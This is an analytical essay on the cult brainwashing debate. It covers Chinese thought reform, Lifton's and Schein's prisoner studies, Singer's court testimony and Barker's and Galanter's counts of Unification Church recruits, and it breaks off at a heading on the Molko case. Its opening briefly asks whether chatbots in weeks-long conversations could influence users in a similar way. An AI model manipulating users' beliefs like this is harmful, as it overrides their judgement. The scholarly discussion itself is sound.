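# The cult brainwashing controversy and what it shows about cultivated commitment

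## Where the idea of brainwashing came from and what it claims

The idea of brainwashing is that one person or group can replace another person's beliefs using techniques that person cannot resist. The word came into English in 1950 as a name for what the Chinese Communists were doing to their prisoners and their own citizens. About twenty years later, American parents, supported by some psychologists and lawyers, used it to explain why their grown children were leaving college for the Unification Church, the Hare Krishna movement and other groups that critics call cults. Scholars who want a neutral term call these groups new religious movements, and most of the sociologists among them thought the brainwashing explanation was wrong. The argument continued in courtrooms and professional bodies for decades. People now ask whether chatbots that talk with one user for weeks can have a similar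 effect.

The puzzle behind the controversy can arise with any group. Suppose a student accepts a dinner invitation from friendly strangers, goes away with them for a weekend, and six months later works full time for a cause she had never heard of before that dinner. She says, sincerely, that nobody forced her and that she has never been happier. Her hosts planned from the start to bring her to this state of mind, and they benefit from it. The puzzle is whether she has agreed to this.

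A person's agreement can be real even if somebody else planted the wish behind it. Parents, teachers, priests, recruiting sergeants and lovers all try to make people want things, and often benefit when they succeed. If that alone cancelled agreement, little agreement would be left. A cultivated commitment is a loyalty, belief or wish brought about by the party that benefits from it, and most people have several. Overridden agreement is narrower. It is a yes given after the influencer has disabled the person's ability to weigh the alternatives. Believers in brainwashing hold that some cultivated commitments are overridden agreements, and their earliest evidence comes from Chinese prisons.

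### The word and the war

Edward Hunter, an American journalist and outspoken anti-communist, used the word "brainwashing" in the *Miami News* in October 1950 and published a book, *Brainwashing in Red China*, the next year. *Brainwashing the cybernetic spectator*, a history of the idea in 1960s film and science, reports that he presented the word as a translation of the Chinese *hsi nao*, "to wash the brain", and said the Chinese had coined the phrase for the forcible indoctrination of adults and children. The Communists' more usual name for their programme translates as "thought reform", and its methods were confession, criticism and re-education. According to the social psychologist Edgar Schein's *Brainwashing* (1960), its premise was that people who grew up outside a Communist society have wrong attitudes by definition and must unlearn them before they can take their place in the new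 society.

The Korean War made Hunter's word famous. In 1952 Colonel Frank Schwable and 35 other captured American airmen publicly confessed to waging germ warfare against North Korea. After the 1953 armistice, 21 Americans and one Briton refused to go home and moved to China. *On 'modified human agents'*, a history of Cold War neuroscience, recounts that newspapers attributed the confessions and refusals to a sophisticated form of mental coercion based on the work of Ivan Pavlov, the Russian physiologist who studied the conditioned reflex.

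Specialists doubted the Pavlov story early, but their caution made little difference to what the public believed. Schein thought the connection very doubtful and pointed out that Soviet and Chinese methods differed a good deal. Soviet police isolated a prisoner to get a confession for a public trial, while the Chinese put him in a small group of other prisoners and wanted him to reform. The physicians Harold Wolff and Hinkle, in *Communist Interrogation and Indoctrination*, observed that writers who tried to define "brainwashing" scientifically only strengthened the public's belief in an esoteric technique. The CIA's *Brainwashing from a Psychological Viewpoint* listed what the word had come to cover: the mass education of a whole country, thought control in the Soviet satellites, the extraction of information, and the intensive re-education of a few selected individuals. A finding about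 one of these is not evidence about the others.

The 22 men who stayed behind, out of several thousand United Nations prisoners, became the most famous evidence for brainwashing. They are poor evidence, because a man's refusal to go home doesn't show how he came to prefer living elsewhere. Some may have believed what the Chinese told them, and any who had collaborated openly also had reason to worry about how they would be received in America.

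### Two studies of prisoners

Later writers on the subject, on both sides, lean on two research projects. Robert Jay Lifton, an American psychiatrist, interviewed prisoners of war on their way home from Korea, and found that their thinking soon returned to normal. In Hong Kong he then interviewed 25 Westerners whom the Chinese had imprisoned and 15 Chinese who had fled after indoctrination at universities. His book, *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961), is a clinician's work, built on long interviews, and only eleven of the forty people appear in it in any detail. From their stories he drew eight themes that in his view mark any setting where someone seeks total control over belief:

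- milieu control: the group governs what members hear, read and say, and in the end what they say to themselves;
- mystical manipulation: leaders stage experiences that seem to happen of their own accord and to serve a higher purpose;
- the demand for purity: the world divides into good and evil, and members must strive for a perfection that they cannot reach;
- the cult of confession: members owe the group every private fault, real or imagined;
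- sacred science: the doctrine is beyond question and also passes for scientific truth;
- loading the language: stock phrases close off a line of thought before it starts;
- doctrine over person: when a member's own experience conflicts with the doctrine, the experience must give way;
- the dispensing of existence: the group decides whose life counts, and outsiders' lives count for less.

Nothing on the list requires a locked door, which made it easy to apply elsewhere.

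Schein was an Army psychologist on the team that examined the prisoners returning from Korea in 1953. He then studied American students, doctors, businessmen and missionaries whom the Chinese had arrested on the mainland and later expelled. A few of them told reporters in Hong Kong that they had been spies and deserved prison, and that the Chinese had been lenient. There was no evidence that they had spied, and their imprisonment had been brutal. For *Coercive Persuasion*, Schein, Schneier and Barker (1961) interviewed fifteen of the returned civilians, some of them three to five years after the experience, and read memoirs and government documents. Schein coined the term "coercive persuasion" for persuading people who cannot leave, and he preferred it to Hunter's "brainwashing".

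The researchers chose the fifteen because each had experienced the full force of thought reform and had either given way or held out. That was a sensible way to learn how the method worked, but it could not show how often it did. A study's result misleads when the people in it differ from those left out in a way that affects the answer. Statisticians call this error a selection effect, and it turns up in nearly every later dispute about brainwashing.

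The prisoners of war are the better guide to frequency. Between 10 and 70 per cent of the captured Americans collaborated at least once, depending on how strictly collaboration was defined. The acts included signing peace petitions, making radio broadcasts and serving on camp peace committees. Schein thought the figures close to meaningless, since the men themselves often could not tell what would count as disloyal. He did write, however, that there was virtually no conversion among them.

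The conditions in the camps explain much of the gap. More than 40 per cent of the prisoners died in the first six months. The Chinese then separated officers from men, planted informers, held back letters unless they brought bad news, and gave extra food to those who cooperated. Prisoners who could trust nobody did what they had to do to survive and withdrew into themselves. The teaching was also often inept. One lecturer told his American audience that very few of them owned cars.

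Still, the camps are a weak test of thought reform at its strongest. Chinese documents declassified since suggest that by the middle of 1951 the Chinese army had largely given up trying to convert its American prisoners, so few conversions would be expected. The strong test took place in mainland prisons, above all in Peking, but Schein guessed that no more than about 50 Americans and Europeans in total went through the full procedure.

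### One prisoner in three stages

Schein took his framework from Kurt Lewin, a social psychologist who had studied how groups and organisations change. On this view, a belief stays in place because the forces supporting it balance the forces opposing it. To change the belief, someone must first upset that balance, which Schein called unfreezing. The person then finds a new position to settle on, which he called changing. In the last stage, refreezing, the new position becomes part of the person's character and relationships. Schein illustrated the process with a prisoner who is a composite of several cases.

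Police arrest him and do not tell him the charge. A judge tells him that he is a criminal, that everyone else can see what his crime is, and that under the government's lenient policy he can expect mercy if he works it out and repents. He finds this ridiculous. Guards put him in a cell with several Chinese prisoners who are further along in their reform but cannot advance until he does. He eats badly and sleeps little. If his hands are manacled behind his back, his cellmates have to feed him. He receives no letters, the guards call him by a number, and he has two minutes to run to the latrine and back. For weeks or months, at all hours, his cellmates shout at him, insult him and sometimes hit him. If he takes up too much room in his sleep, they accuse him of bourgeois selfishness. When he says that he is a doctor or a missionary, they answer that he is a criminal. When he invents a confession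 to satisfy them, they reject it as insincere.

Schein and colleagues thought that hunger and cold mattered less than the prisoner's loss of everyone who could have confirmed his sense of who he was. They compared his position with Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people gave plainly wrong answers to a simple question of perception after everyone else in the room had done so. A single ally was enough to break the effect in those experiments, but the prisoner had none.

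The change begins when he notices that his cellmates are sincerely trying to reform, and he starts to feel guilty for hating them. One of them may have had the same profession or a similar life. Through this man he comes to understand what the Communists called the people's standpoint, from which an act is a crime if it could have harmed the Chinese people, whatever the person intended. By this standard, he finds he has something to confess. His letter home about a trip through farm country could have given the enemy economic information. His evenings with embassy staff gave comfort to reactionaries. He has not made up any of these facts, but he now judges them by a different rule. His cellmates become friendly, and for the first time since his arrest he does not feel alone.

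Refreezing starts in the cell, where the prisoner learns in study sessions the theory that justifies his new belief, and the other prisoners praise him for it. A court sentences him to roughly the time he has already served, and the authorities expel him from China. This support stops once he crosses into Hong Kong. Whether the new belief lasts depends on how well it fits the rest of his character and whether the people who matter to him at home share it.

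Not every prisoner confessed or changed his mind. Those between 25 and 35 changed most, and the oldest seldom did either. Prisoners who knew Chinese well were easier to influence, and some protected themselves by "forgetting" the language. Those who had seen the Communists' violent land reform before their arrest were likely to believe nothing the Communists said afterwards. Father Phillips, a Jesuit held in Shanghai, nearly gave in one day at a prison window. He thought of the priests and students who had gone to jail before him, and his shame at the temptation helped him hold out. Schein and colleagues treat him as the clearest published case of someone the method did not influence at all. They admitted that all these findings rest on a handful of people, and they offered their conclusions as hypotheses.

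### Saying it and believing it

A confession by itself reveals little about belief. An early review of *Coercive Persuasion*, which the CIA has since put on its website, concluded that the setting made it very hard for a prisoner to avoid making some sort of confession, but left open how far he was forced to accept the view behind it.

Schein and colleagues found that prisoners who signed similar statements had different states of mind. Some signed only what was technically true and came home composed, with no sense of guilt. Others signed things they knew to be false, despised themselves for it and hated the Communists more than before. A few of them went on lecture tours to speak against the Communists. Another small group matches the popular picture of the brainwashed man. They got off the train in Hong Kong praising their jailers in slogans, seemed to be keeping up a front, and over the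 following weeks or months came to think that the Chinese had forced it all on them.

A very few kept what they had learned. Some of these wavered for years between gratitude and horror. Others were at peace with it, still believed in their guilt, and worried about things like whether it was selfish to buy a house. Schein gave no percentages for these outcomes. Even the subjects who changed most had not transferred their loyalty to the Chinese Communist Party. They had moved somewhat to the left politically, but no further than many American leftists who had never been in a Chinese prison.

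Whether a prisoner's professed views lasted after release is not a reliable test of whether he had believed them or only complied. He returned to family, newspapers and an anti-communist country, which also influenced him, so a belief that faded there may have been real while it lasted. Schein and colleagues also described people who fit neither category. They argued that a person in a closed institution or a totalitarian state can come to hold opinions purely as a way of getting along, and can learn to control private thoughts as well as public ones. Such a person is not lying, but the opinion isn't based on experience or argument, and it does not last once the authority behind it changes its line or disappears.

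### From the prison to the open door

In 1974 a small left-wing group, the Symbionese Liberation Army, kidnapped the newspaper heiress Patty Hearst. Some weeks later she announced that she had joined the group, and she took part in a bank robbery. Her lawyer argued at trial that her captors had done to her what the Chinese had done to prisoners in Korea, but the jury convicted her.

Hearst had been held captive, but the young people in the Unification Church had walked in on their own. To apply the theory to them, its supporters had to show that brainwashing did not require captivity. The best known of these supporters was Margaret Singer, a psychologist who had tested returned prisoners of war with Schein in the 1950s and later testified in court against new religious movements. According to the sociologist James Richardson (1993), in *A Social Psychological Critique of "Brainwashing" Claims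 About Recruitment to New Religions*, she argued that psychological coercion had replaced physical coercion and was more effective. On this view, a group that could influence recruits through affection, guilt and peer pressure did not need guards.

Many people found this convincing. Richardson cites a survey of 383 people in one Nevada county, of whom 78 per cent believed in brainwashing and 30 per cent thought that someone must be brainwashed to join a religious cult. When pollsters put a similar question to 1,000 New York residents, 43 per cent agreed.

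Richardson objects that the theory misrepresents the studies it rests on. He writes that the methods Lifton and Schein studied got little more than short-term compliance from captives, yet their successors cite them to explain lasting changes of belief in people who were free to leave. Borrowing a distinction from two fellow critics, Dick Anthony and Thomas Robbins, he describes the early work as soft determinism, in which people under pressure still had their own characters. He sees Singer and her colleague Richard Ofshe as hard determinists, who held that the right technique could turn anyone into a robot. Richardson adds that Lifton explicitly refused to let his ideas be used in legal attacks on cults, and that neither Lifton's forty subjects nor Schein's fifteen were representative.

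He is largely right about the results. But he passes quickly over the few civilians in whom Schein found "substantial and lasting" changes, the cases a believer in brainwashing would want to discuss. The point about small samples also applies to both sides, because fifteen hand-picked people cannot show whether thought reform usually works or usually fails.

Richardson is less convincing on Schein's own attitude. He says neither Schein nor Lifton was comfortable applying the work to settings without coercion, yet Schein and colleagues do something close to that at the end of their book. They compare the Chinese prison with convents, mental hospitals, military academies, fraternity initiations, religious revivals and Alcoholics Anonymous, and they write that their model fits anyone whom physical, social or psychological forces keep from leaving. Singer could fairly have quoted that, as well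 as their finding that the cellmates mattered more than the hunger, and that a judge who stayed calm and reasonable had more success with prisoners than one who made them angry.

But the same chapter contains a better argument for her opponents. Schein and colleagues called their model morally neutral and warned against condemning a method just because the Communists had used it. If a novice in a convent and a recruit to the Unification Church go through the same three stages, the stages cannot be what makes the recruit a victim.

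People still disagree about why members stay in a group they are physically free to leave. A member who leaves may lose friends, a marriage, a livelihood, a sense of identity and, in some faiths, the hope of salvation. Together these losses are the exit cost, which can be very high. But a member who weighs them and stays has still made a decision that a prisoner in manacles cannot make. To show that group pressure can hold people as physical restraint does, Singer's side needed evidence from people who were free to leave. The prison studies could not provide it, because every Westerner in them had been a captive.

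### Four claims under one name

People who argue about brainwashing often treat four separate claims as one: that the influence is strong, that nobody can resist it, that nothing can reverse it, and that it makes the person's agreement invalid.

The prison accounts show that the influence can be strong. Men and women with every reason to hate their jailers came out defending them. To call the technique irresistible is a much larger claim, because it covers everyone exposed to it, and the evidence from the prisons counts against it. Schein concluded that the methods were "not diabolical, new, or irresistible". Researchers can test whether recruits to an open group can resist by counting how many people come to a workshop and how many of them join. The British sociologist Eileen Barker later did this for the Unification Church.

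The evidence also counts against the claim that brainwashing is irreversible. Most of the civilians who came out of China converted had second thoughts without being forced, several within a year. This matters for deprogramming, the attempt to make someone give up a group's beliefs, which originally involved abducting and confining the member. Parents who paid for it had to assume that their son or daughter had not chosen to join and would never be able to choose to leave.

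Unlike the other three claims, the claim about void agreement concerns which agreements ought to bind people, so counting can inform it but cannot settle it. The law already covered some such cases long before Hunter. Under the doctrine of undue influence, a court can undo a gift or contract that someone obtained by abusing another person's trust, dependence or weakness. The court need not find that the technique would have worked on anybody else. For example, a nephew who cuts his ailing aunt off from her friends and then has her change her will may have used methods that would have failed on a healthier woman.

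So an influence can be temporary and resistible and still invalidate an agreement. A man who signs away his house while drunk is sober the next morning, but his signature may be worthless. An influence can also be irresistible and lasting without invalidating a commitment. Small children cannot resist the language and religion their parents give them, and often keep both for life, yet few people would call a grown believer's prayers void for that reason. When critics of the brainwashing theory show that most recruits leave, they refute the claim that the influence is irresistible and irreversible, but they do not show that those who stayed did so freely. Their opponents make the opposite mistake when they treat detailed accounts of a recruiter's skill and planning as proof that the recruit never really agreed.

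To prove that, one would have to show that the recruiter disabled the recruit's ability to weigh alternatives, and it is hard to say whether even Schein's prisoner meets that standard. By the time he confesses, he is reasoning carefully, but from premises his cellmates gave him, and he can hear no others. One could say that his judgement is intact but has no alternatives to weigh, or that reasoning under those conditions no longer counts as judgement. The answer makes little practical difference in a prison, since locking him up was wrong whatever went on in his head, but it is crucial for someone who chose to attend a church weekend and could have gone home on Sunday.

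## Barker's and Galanter's counts of who joined the Unification Church

The Unification Church was the obvious place to test the brainwashing theory on people who were free to go home after a weekend. Sun Myung Moon, whom his followers regard as the Messiah, founded it in Seoul in 1954. It had few Western converts until he settled in the United States and toured the country in the early 1970s. After that, its members, whom newspapers called "Moonies", were often seen selling flowers and handing out tracts on American and British streets. They were unpopular. Barker (2018), in *The Unification Church*, describes a survey from the late 1970s that asked just over a thousand Americans about 155 well-known people. One per cent admired Moon, and no one on the list scored lower. Only the killer Charles Manson had a larger share of people who said they did not admire him.

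Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, began studying the church when deprogrammers were telling parents that its techniques were irresistible and irreversible. Some parents paid them tens of thousands of dollars to kidnap their adult children. People who believed the deprogrammers' claims relied mainly on what former members said, especially those whom a deprogrammer had talked out of the faith. Barker also counted the people who attended the same workshops but did not join.

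### The weekend and its lectures

Recruiters met people in the street and invited them to a local centre. Those who became interested could attend a residential weekend in the country. *And the Wisdom to Know the Difference?* (Barker, 2003) points out that by then they already thought the church might have something to offer them. A journalist who attended one of these weekends for The Spectator (1981) found a bright, clean farm in Wiltshire where men and women slept in separate farmhouses. There were pictures of Moon here and there, but nobody mentioned who he was. One guest was a young Canadian who had been in England for two days.

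The lectures taught the *Divine Principle*, the book of Moon's revelations, which presents the Bible as the story of God's attempts to found a sinless family. In this account, God meant Adam and Eve to marry once they were ready, but Lucifer seduced Eve, she seduced Adam, and their descendants inherited a fallen nature. Jesus came to repair this but died before he could marry. A long comparison of historical periods leads to the conclusion that a new Messiah would be born between 1917 and 1930 in Korea, where Moon was born in 1920.

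Guests heard all this with very little privacy. Barker, in *In God's Name* (2006), writes that the church had almost complete control of their surroundings. The weekend cut guests off from the outside world, they could hardly talk to each other without a member present, and they were likely to have company even on a visit to the bathroom. Marc Galanter, an American psychiatrist who observed similar workshops in the United States, saw that members discouraged any conversation that strayed from the theme. The leaders also put enough members into each discussion group to control it, so they could often head off dissent before anyone voiced it.

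In Asch's experiments, having a single ally made people much less likely to conform, and something similar happened at a seven-day workshop in Barrytown, New York. Guests there were supposed to confide only in "buddies", who were all long-standing members. One guest who had doubts found four others who felt the same, and the five met secretly in the early hours to smoke and compare notes. Two days later they openly refused to cooperate with the buddy system and demanded time to talk freely. Organisers who want to prevent such meetings have a good reason to accompany guests even to the bathroom.

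After the first weekend, guests could attend a week-long workshop and then one of about three weeks before they committed themselves.

### Barker's test

Barker came to the subject by accident. She was studying scientists who claimed that science could prove or disprove religious doctrines when she was invited to a conference in London, which she then discovered the Unification Church was behind. At a later meeting she talked to Matthew, a member with a good history degree from Cambridge, and wondered why he spent his days selling flowers. According to Barker (2011), in *Stepping out of the Ivory Tower*, Matthew later complained to her about a sociologist who was going to speak on the church and had learned about it only from the media and one disaffected former member. She replied that the sociologist had little choice, because the church did not let researchers in. Matthew asked whether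 she would do a study if it did.

Barker took about two years to get the conditions she wanted. The Social Science Research Council, a British public funding body, funded her work, and the church gave her a complete list of its British members so that she could choose interviewees at random. Her interviews usually lasted eight hours or more. She also lived in Unification centres for days or weeks at a time, attended workshops, and gave questionnaires to members and comparison groups. Field's *Demographic profile of members and prospective joiners of the Unification Church* lists the survey data from 1978 and 1979, which cover 224 British members, 217 people who had attended workshops, and 1,621 who had applied to attend one.

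Barker's critics called her an apologist for cults, and some called her a Moonie, though she testified as an expert witness both for and against new religions. A more serious worry comes from her own remark in 1995 that scholars who think a movement has been unfairly attacked become less willing to publish the bad things about it that are true. That is a reason for some caution about her descriptions of life in the centres, but sympathy is less likely to affect a count of who joined and who went home.

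Barker needed a definition of choice before she could count anything. She thought it nearly impossible to measure whether a person is free, but in *The Making of a Moonie* (1984) she defined choice as something she could look for in a particular place over a short time. By her definition, choosing involves reflection in the present, memory of the past and imagination of possible futures. A person is an active agent in deciding between two or more options if he can anticipate that they may exist and if he guides his judgement by his earlier experience and by values and interests he had already formed.

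Suppose a guest's hosts are urging her on Sunday evening to stay for the week. By Barker's definition, she makes a choice if she stops to think, remembers the life she left on Friday, can picture both staying and going, and decides partly by what she cared about before the weekend. Such a choice is close to the opposite of an overridden agreement. But the definition does not require her beliefs about the options to be true, so a guest whom the recruiters have deceived could still be choosing in Barker's sense. This difficulty later came before the court in the Molko lawsuit.

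Barker's test had four variables: the person (including character, history, hopes and fears), the workshop, and the two possible outcomes, joining the church or returning to ordinary life. Her null hypothesis, the claim she set out to test and if possible reject, was that the workshop alone decides the outcome. If that were true, every guest would join, whoever they were.

Strictly speaking, one guest who goes home without joining is enough to refute a claim this strong. But parents were hearing it from deprogrammers and reading it in the newspapers, and some were acting on it.

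### Out of a thousand guests

Barker followed more than a thousand people who attended a residential workshop in the London area during 1979. About 90 per cent of them did not join, and most of those who did left within two years, without a deprogrammer or any other outside help.

Other writers' accounts of these results differ slightly. A review of her book in The Spectator (1984) gives 10 per cent as the share who joined for more than a week and 4 per cent as the share who were still full-time members two years later, which fits what Barker says. Another summary gives 8 per cent for those who stayed more than a week. Wikipedia's article on *The Making of a Moonie* quotes the economist Laurence Iannaccone, who says that under 25 per cent joined and 5 per cent were still in the church after a year. He adds that fewer than one in 200 of those who visited a centre remained, but those visitors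 were a much larger group than the workshop guests. His figure of under 25 per cent is consistent with 10 per cent but misleadingly loose.

The high turnover explains an argument Barker once had on the radio. She said there were fewer than 150 Moonies in Britain, and indignant listeners rang in. The chair of FAIR, a British group that campaigned against cults, called to say he knew of hundreds of people who had joined. Both could have been right if members left about as fast as new ones arrived. Barker (1986) estimates in *Religious Movements* that the church never had more than 10,000 full-time members in the West, although 30,000 or more may have passed through it in the 1970s.

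About twenty-five years after the London study, Barker found that most of the first generation of children born to members had also left. She counts this as further evidence that the church was not very good at controlling people. But these children were raised in the church, so their leaving is evidence about upbringing, and only weak evidence about what happened to strangers who attended a weekend workshop.

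In 1980 Galanter published a study of 104 potential converts at workshops in the United States. Seventy-one per cent, or about 74 people, left after the first two days. Of the roughly 30 who stayed, about 9 finally joined, which was 9 per cent of the original group. Because the sample was small, his data are compatible with a true joining rate of about 5 to 16 per cent. Barker, working separately in another country, also found that roughly nine out of ten guests did not join.

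Galanter's stages also show how easy it is to misread the results of a series of workshops. Fewer than one in ten of all the guests joined, compared with nearly one in three of those who stayed past the weekend. Most of the guests who weren't interested had gone home by then, so the joining rate would have risen even if the later lectures had persuaded nobody. The longer programme may have been much more powerful than the weekend, but the higher rate alone doesn't show that it was.

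### What the totals leave open

Suppose 1,000 people attend a workshop and 100 of them join. The workshop is not irresistible, since 900 people did not join. To find out how much it influenced the 100 who joined, a researcher would need to know how many of the 1,000 would have joined without it.

Some people would have joined without the workshop. Barker met a few members who had read the *Divine Principle* on their own and joined without ever attending one. If 10 of the 1,000 would have joined anyway, the workshop multiplied the chance of joining by ten, and 90 of the 100 new members would not be there without it. If only 2 would have joined anyway, it multiplied the chance by fifty. If 90 would have joined anyway, perhaps because they had made up their minds before they got on the bus, the workshop did very little. In all three cases, an observer would count 100 people who joined and 900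 who went home.

The totals are just as uninformative about how the 100 were persuaded. Let *s* be the share of guests whom the workshop overwhelms, so that they cannot do otherwise than join, and let *c* be the chance that any other guest joins by choice. The overall joining rate is then *s* + (1 − *s*)*c*, and a great many combinations make it equal to 10 per cent. Three of them are:

| Guests overwhelmed | Guests who joined by choice | Guests who went home | Chance of joining by choice among everyone else |
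|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| 50 | 50 | 900 | 5.3% |
| 100 | 0 | 900 | 0% |

The count shows that no more than a tenth of the guests can have been overwhelmed, so anyone who claims that the workshop would work on an average visitor is wrong. But parents who feared for a particular daughter were asking about the people who joined, and the count leaves open whether none, some or all of those people were overwhelmed.

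The same is true of the members who left. A woman who leaves after eighteen months may have joined by choice and grown tired of the church, or she may have been unable to choose at first and recovered later.

In her 2002 presidential address to the Association for the Sociology of Religion, published in 2003, Barker says that the workshop could not by itself explain the outcome, and that the individual must collaborate at least to some extent. The first claim follows from the count, but the second needs more evidence, because the totals would be the same if the workshop had overwhelmed a minority who did not collaborate in any useful sense. Her later statement that the evidence had "unambiguously refuted" the original hypothesis is also correct, because that hypothesis was about everybody.

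Barker has written about a woman she calls Amy, who may have belonged to such a minority in a different movement. Amy answered an advertisement for yoga classes in her early twenties, liked the group's mixture of meditation and charity work, and eventually moved in. Later the group sent her to a remote training centre in South America, where she fasted for long periods, slept little, lived in fear of punishment, and suffered sexual abuse that was passed off as a lesson in detachment. She ended up in prison for her part in an attempted hijacking. In 2006 Barker thought it unhelpful to call her a brainwashed zombie. In 2013, apparently writing about the same woman, Barker said that social pressures had controlled the woman's mind to an arguably almost irresistible and irreversible degree. Even if a count had shown that nearly everyone at Amy's first yoga class left without joining, it would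 not have predicted what happened to her.

### The people who joined

The workshop could not explain why one guest joined and another did not, so Barker compared joiners with non-joiners, and both with people of similar age and background who had nothing to do with the church. Few researchers on new religions made such comparisons at the time, and she complained about this in 1986. One study she cites explained that young people join cults to find a family, seek security, rebel, have an adventure or get attention, among other reasons. She remarked that after reading enough of these explanations, one could be at a loss to understand why every young adult was not a member.

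The comparison let Barker separate two explanations, suggestibility and susceptibility, and her book has a chapter on each. Suggestible people give way to whatever pressure is put on them, while susceptible people already want what the church offers. If the workshop succeeded by wearing down resistance, weak and suggestible guests should have joined more often than the rest.

The people who joined the Unification Church were disproportionately white, middle-class young people who hoped to make the world better, and many were looking for a religious answer to its problems. Barker often found it easier to see them as joining because of their families than in spite of them, since their parents had brought them up to be idealistic and to achieve things. The church gave them a way to do both. They came to believe that each dollar they raised and each visitor they brought to a centre helped to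 build the Kingdom of Heaven on earth, which gave them a way to measure what they achieved and a reason to sell flowers for twelve hours.

That people's existing values helped to predict who joined is better evidence for choice than the 90 per cent figure, because Barker's definition of choice requires people to use values they already had. If the workshop had disabled everyone's judgement, it would be surprising for idealists to be the ones who joined.

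However, recruits' old values would also match their new commitment if the recruiters had found a way to use idealism. People who give their savings to a swindler also differ from those who turn him down, because they have savings and want a better return than the bank offers, and that wish leads them into the fraud. An ordinary persuader and a skilled manipulator will both do best with people who already care about what they are offering, so we cannot distinguish the two by a match between old values and new commitment. We would have to know whether idealists at the workshop could still ask if joining was a good way to improve the world, and be listened to if they answered no.

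Members may also misremember what they were like before they joined. Barker notes that people's accounts of their conversions become more selective over time, and a member who now believes that God led him to the church has good reason to remember himself as a seeker. The 1,621 applicants' answers are useful here, assuming they gave them before the weekend, because they could not yet know how it would turn out.

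The same difficulty affects an earlier American study by Galanter and colleagues, *The "Moonies"* (1979), which at first seems to contradict Barker. A representative sample of 237 members filled in a 216-item questionnaire. They scored lower on general well-being than a comparison group of the same age and sex, and reported that they had been considerably more distressed before they converted. Perhaps unhappy people are easier to recruit, or perhaps converts learn to describe their old lives as miserable, since most religions encourage this. Barker's 1986 review lists the study among several that found little sign of anything abnormal in converts, and adds that some clinical psychologists strongly disagreed. Even if the distress was real, unhappy people can still weigh alternatives, though they may have a low opinion of their old lives.

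Barker could not decide who attended the workshop. Her guests had chosen to come, so they were already more interested than the uninvolved people in her comparison group. Hardly any of the uninvolved people joined, but that doesn't show how many guests would have joined without the workshop.

A randomised trial could have measured how strongly the workshop affected joining. Researchers could have drawn lots to send half the applicants to a workshop immediately and ask the other half to wait six months, then compared how many in each half had joined. Because only chance would separate the two groups, any large difference between them would be due to the workshop. Universities and churches would understandably have been reluctant to run such a trial. If 10 per cent of one half joined and 1 per cent of the other, we could say with confidence that the workshop multiplied the chance of joining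 by ten, but we would need another way to learn whether it did so by giving people reasons or by making them unable to consider any.

### Is four per cent a lot?

Michael Langone, an American psychologist who worked with former cult members and their families, drew the opposite conclusion from Barker's figures. He argued in 1993 that the overnight programme was remarkably successful if almost 4 per cent of the people who came to it were still members two years later. About 1 per cent of the people at Billy Graham's Christian rallies came forward when he called them to the altar, and they went back to their jobs and families afterwards, whereas the Moonies who stayed had given up theirs.

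This is a good reply to the view that 90 per cent refusal means weak influence. A company would not consider a recruitment weekend a failure if one visitor in twenty-five went on to work for it full-time for almost no pay.

The comparison with Graham is weaker. His audiences included anybody who came to a stadium for an evening, and many of them were presumably believers already. Barker's guests had met members, become curious and given up a weekend. People who have gone that far will join more often, whatever happens to them there. A fairer comparison would be with people who spend a weekend in a monastery because they are wondering about becoming monks, and 4 per cent might not look high beside the proportion of them who join. Barker herself writes that being born into Islam or Roman Catholicism is a far more efficient way of acquiring a religion than any technique the new movements have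 used. That is true, but it does not answer Langone, who was talking about what can be done to an adult in a few days.

Others on Langone's side say that no responsible advocate ever claimed mind control works on everyone. They compare it to a fishing net, which catches some fish even though smaller ones swim through its holes. Langone made a related complaint in 2005, that sociologists had been arguing with an extreme version of the theory and hardly ever quoted what the psychologists had written. Margaret Singer, for example, wrote in 1979 that cults used practices that "constrict attention, limit personal relationships, and devalue reasoning", effects that such practices can have even on people who then leave.

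The complaint is partly fair. Barker's count refutes the deprogrammers much more thoroughly than it refutes that sentence of Singer's. But if the milder theory defines mind control by a group's methods and not by their results, then the number of guests who joined or went home can't be evidence for or against it. One could say that every guest at the Wiltshire farm was under mind control, even those who were bored. And once the theory's defenders admit that the effect depends on who the guest is, they have accepted Barker's main finding. They then need an independent way to identify the people on whom the methods work, since otherwise the only evidence that someone was susceptible is that he joined.

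Some defenders of the brainwashing thesis respond that recruitment only creates the opportunity, and that the real mind control begins after a person has joined. If so, the workshop counts cover the wrong period, and the question becomes why long-term members stay.

### London and Boonville

A more practical objection is that Barker went to the wrong workshops. American critics who spoke of brainwashing by the Moonies usually had in mind a farm at Boonville in northern California. Langone thought its methods fitted the brainwashing model far better than those of any other group, because they were systematic and worked comparatively well. He had also heard that some English members considered their American counterparts fanatics, and suggested that Boonville may have been extreme even for the Unification Church.

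Former guests' accounts partly support him. The New York Review of Books retells the story of Chris Edwards, who came to Boonville for a weekend, signed up for another week and then pledged to stay for three more. Somebody listened in when he made a telephone call. He felt that he was merging into the group, and he fell asleep with childhood memories of cookies and warm milk. He wrote that he had found the warmth and acceptance that college had not given him. The Harvard Crimson's *The Road Not Taken*, from 1977, describes a more detached guest. Eric, a Harvard student who did not want to go back and write his thesis, spent two weeks there playing dodgeball, working on the farm and listening to lectures. He felt the tension rise and suspected that something was wrong. Neither man knew when he arrived that the farm belonged to the Unification Church, and Eric found out on about the fifth day.

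Barker also did research in California at Camp K, another Unification workshop, where the staff asked guests for their dreams every morning before breakfast and interpreted them for the guests. Galanti, an anthropologist, spent three days at the same camp under an assumed identity. In *Brainwashing and the Moonies* (1984), she reports that she had expected to find brainwashing and did not, but was struck by how subtly and strongly the members influenced her. Both sides can quote her account, and it may be the most useful of all, because she went in on her guard and was still influenced a little.

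Galanter's figure is the other reply to the objection that the London workshops were mild. He found that 9 per cent joined in the United States, and Barker found 10 per cent in London, so the supposed mildness cannot have made much difference to the overall joining rate. Neither figure shows that the rate was also low at Boonville, where the hosts worked harder, kept guests longer and hid who they were, since one camp in a national church can behave quite unlike the others.

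But Boonville's reputation also reflects a selection effect, as Langone himself saw. In an early survey of 426 former members of 48 groups, 44 per cent had belonged to the Unification Church and 70 per cent had been through deprogramming. In his later survey of 301 former members of 101 groups, the figures were 5 per cent and 13 per cent. The first parents' organisations included a great many families with children in the Unification Church, and many of those children had passed through Boonville, so for years people in those organisations thought of that camp whenever they thought of cults. Langone used to call this the "Moonification" of the subject.

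Boonville's guests may have been unusual too. Eric was travelling, far from home and in no hurry to return, and the recruiters in San Francisco met many young people like him. The English branch also found some, such as the Canadian in Wiltshire. If California had more of them, its camp would have gained more members even with identical lectures. A fair comparison would have to start with everybody who got on the bus to Boonville, including those who were home by Monday, whom journalists and parents' groups had no reason to interview.

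## The Molko case and consent obtained by deception

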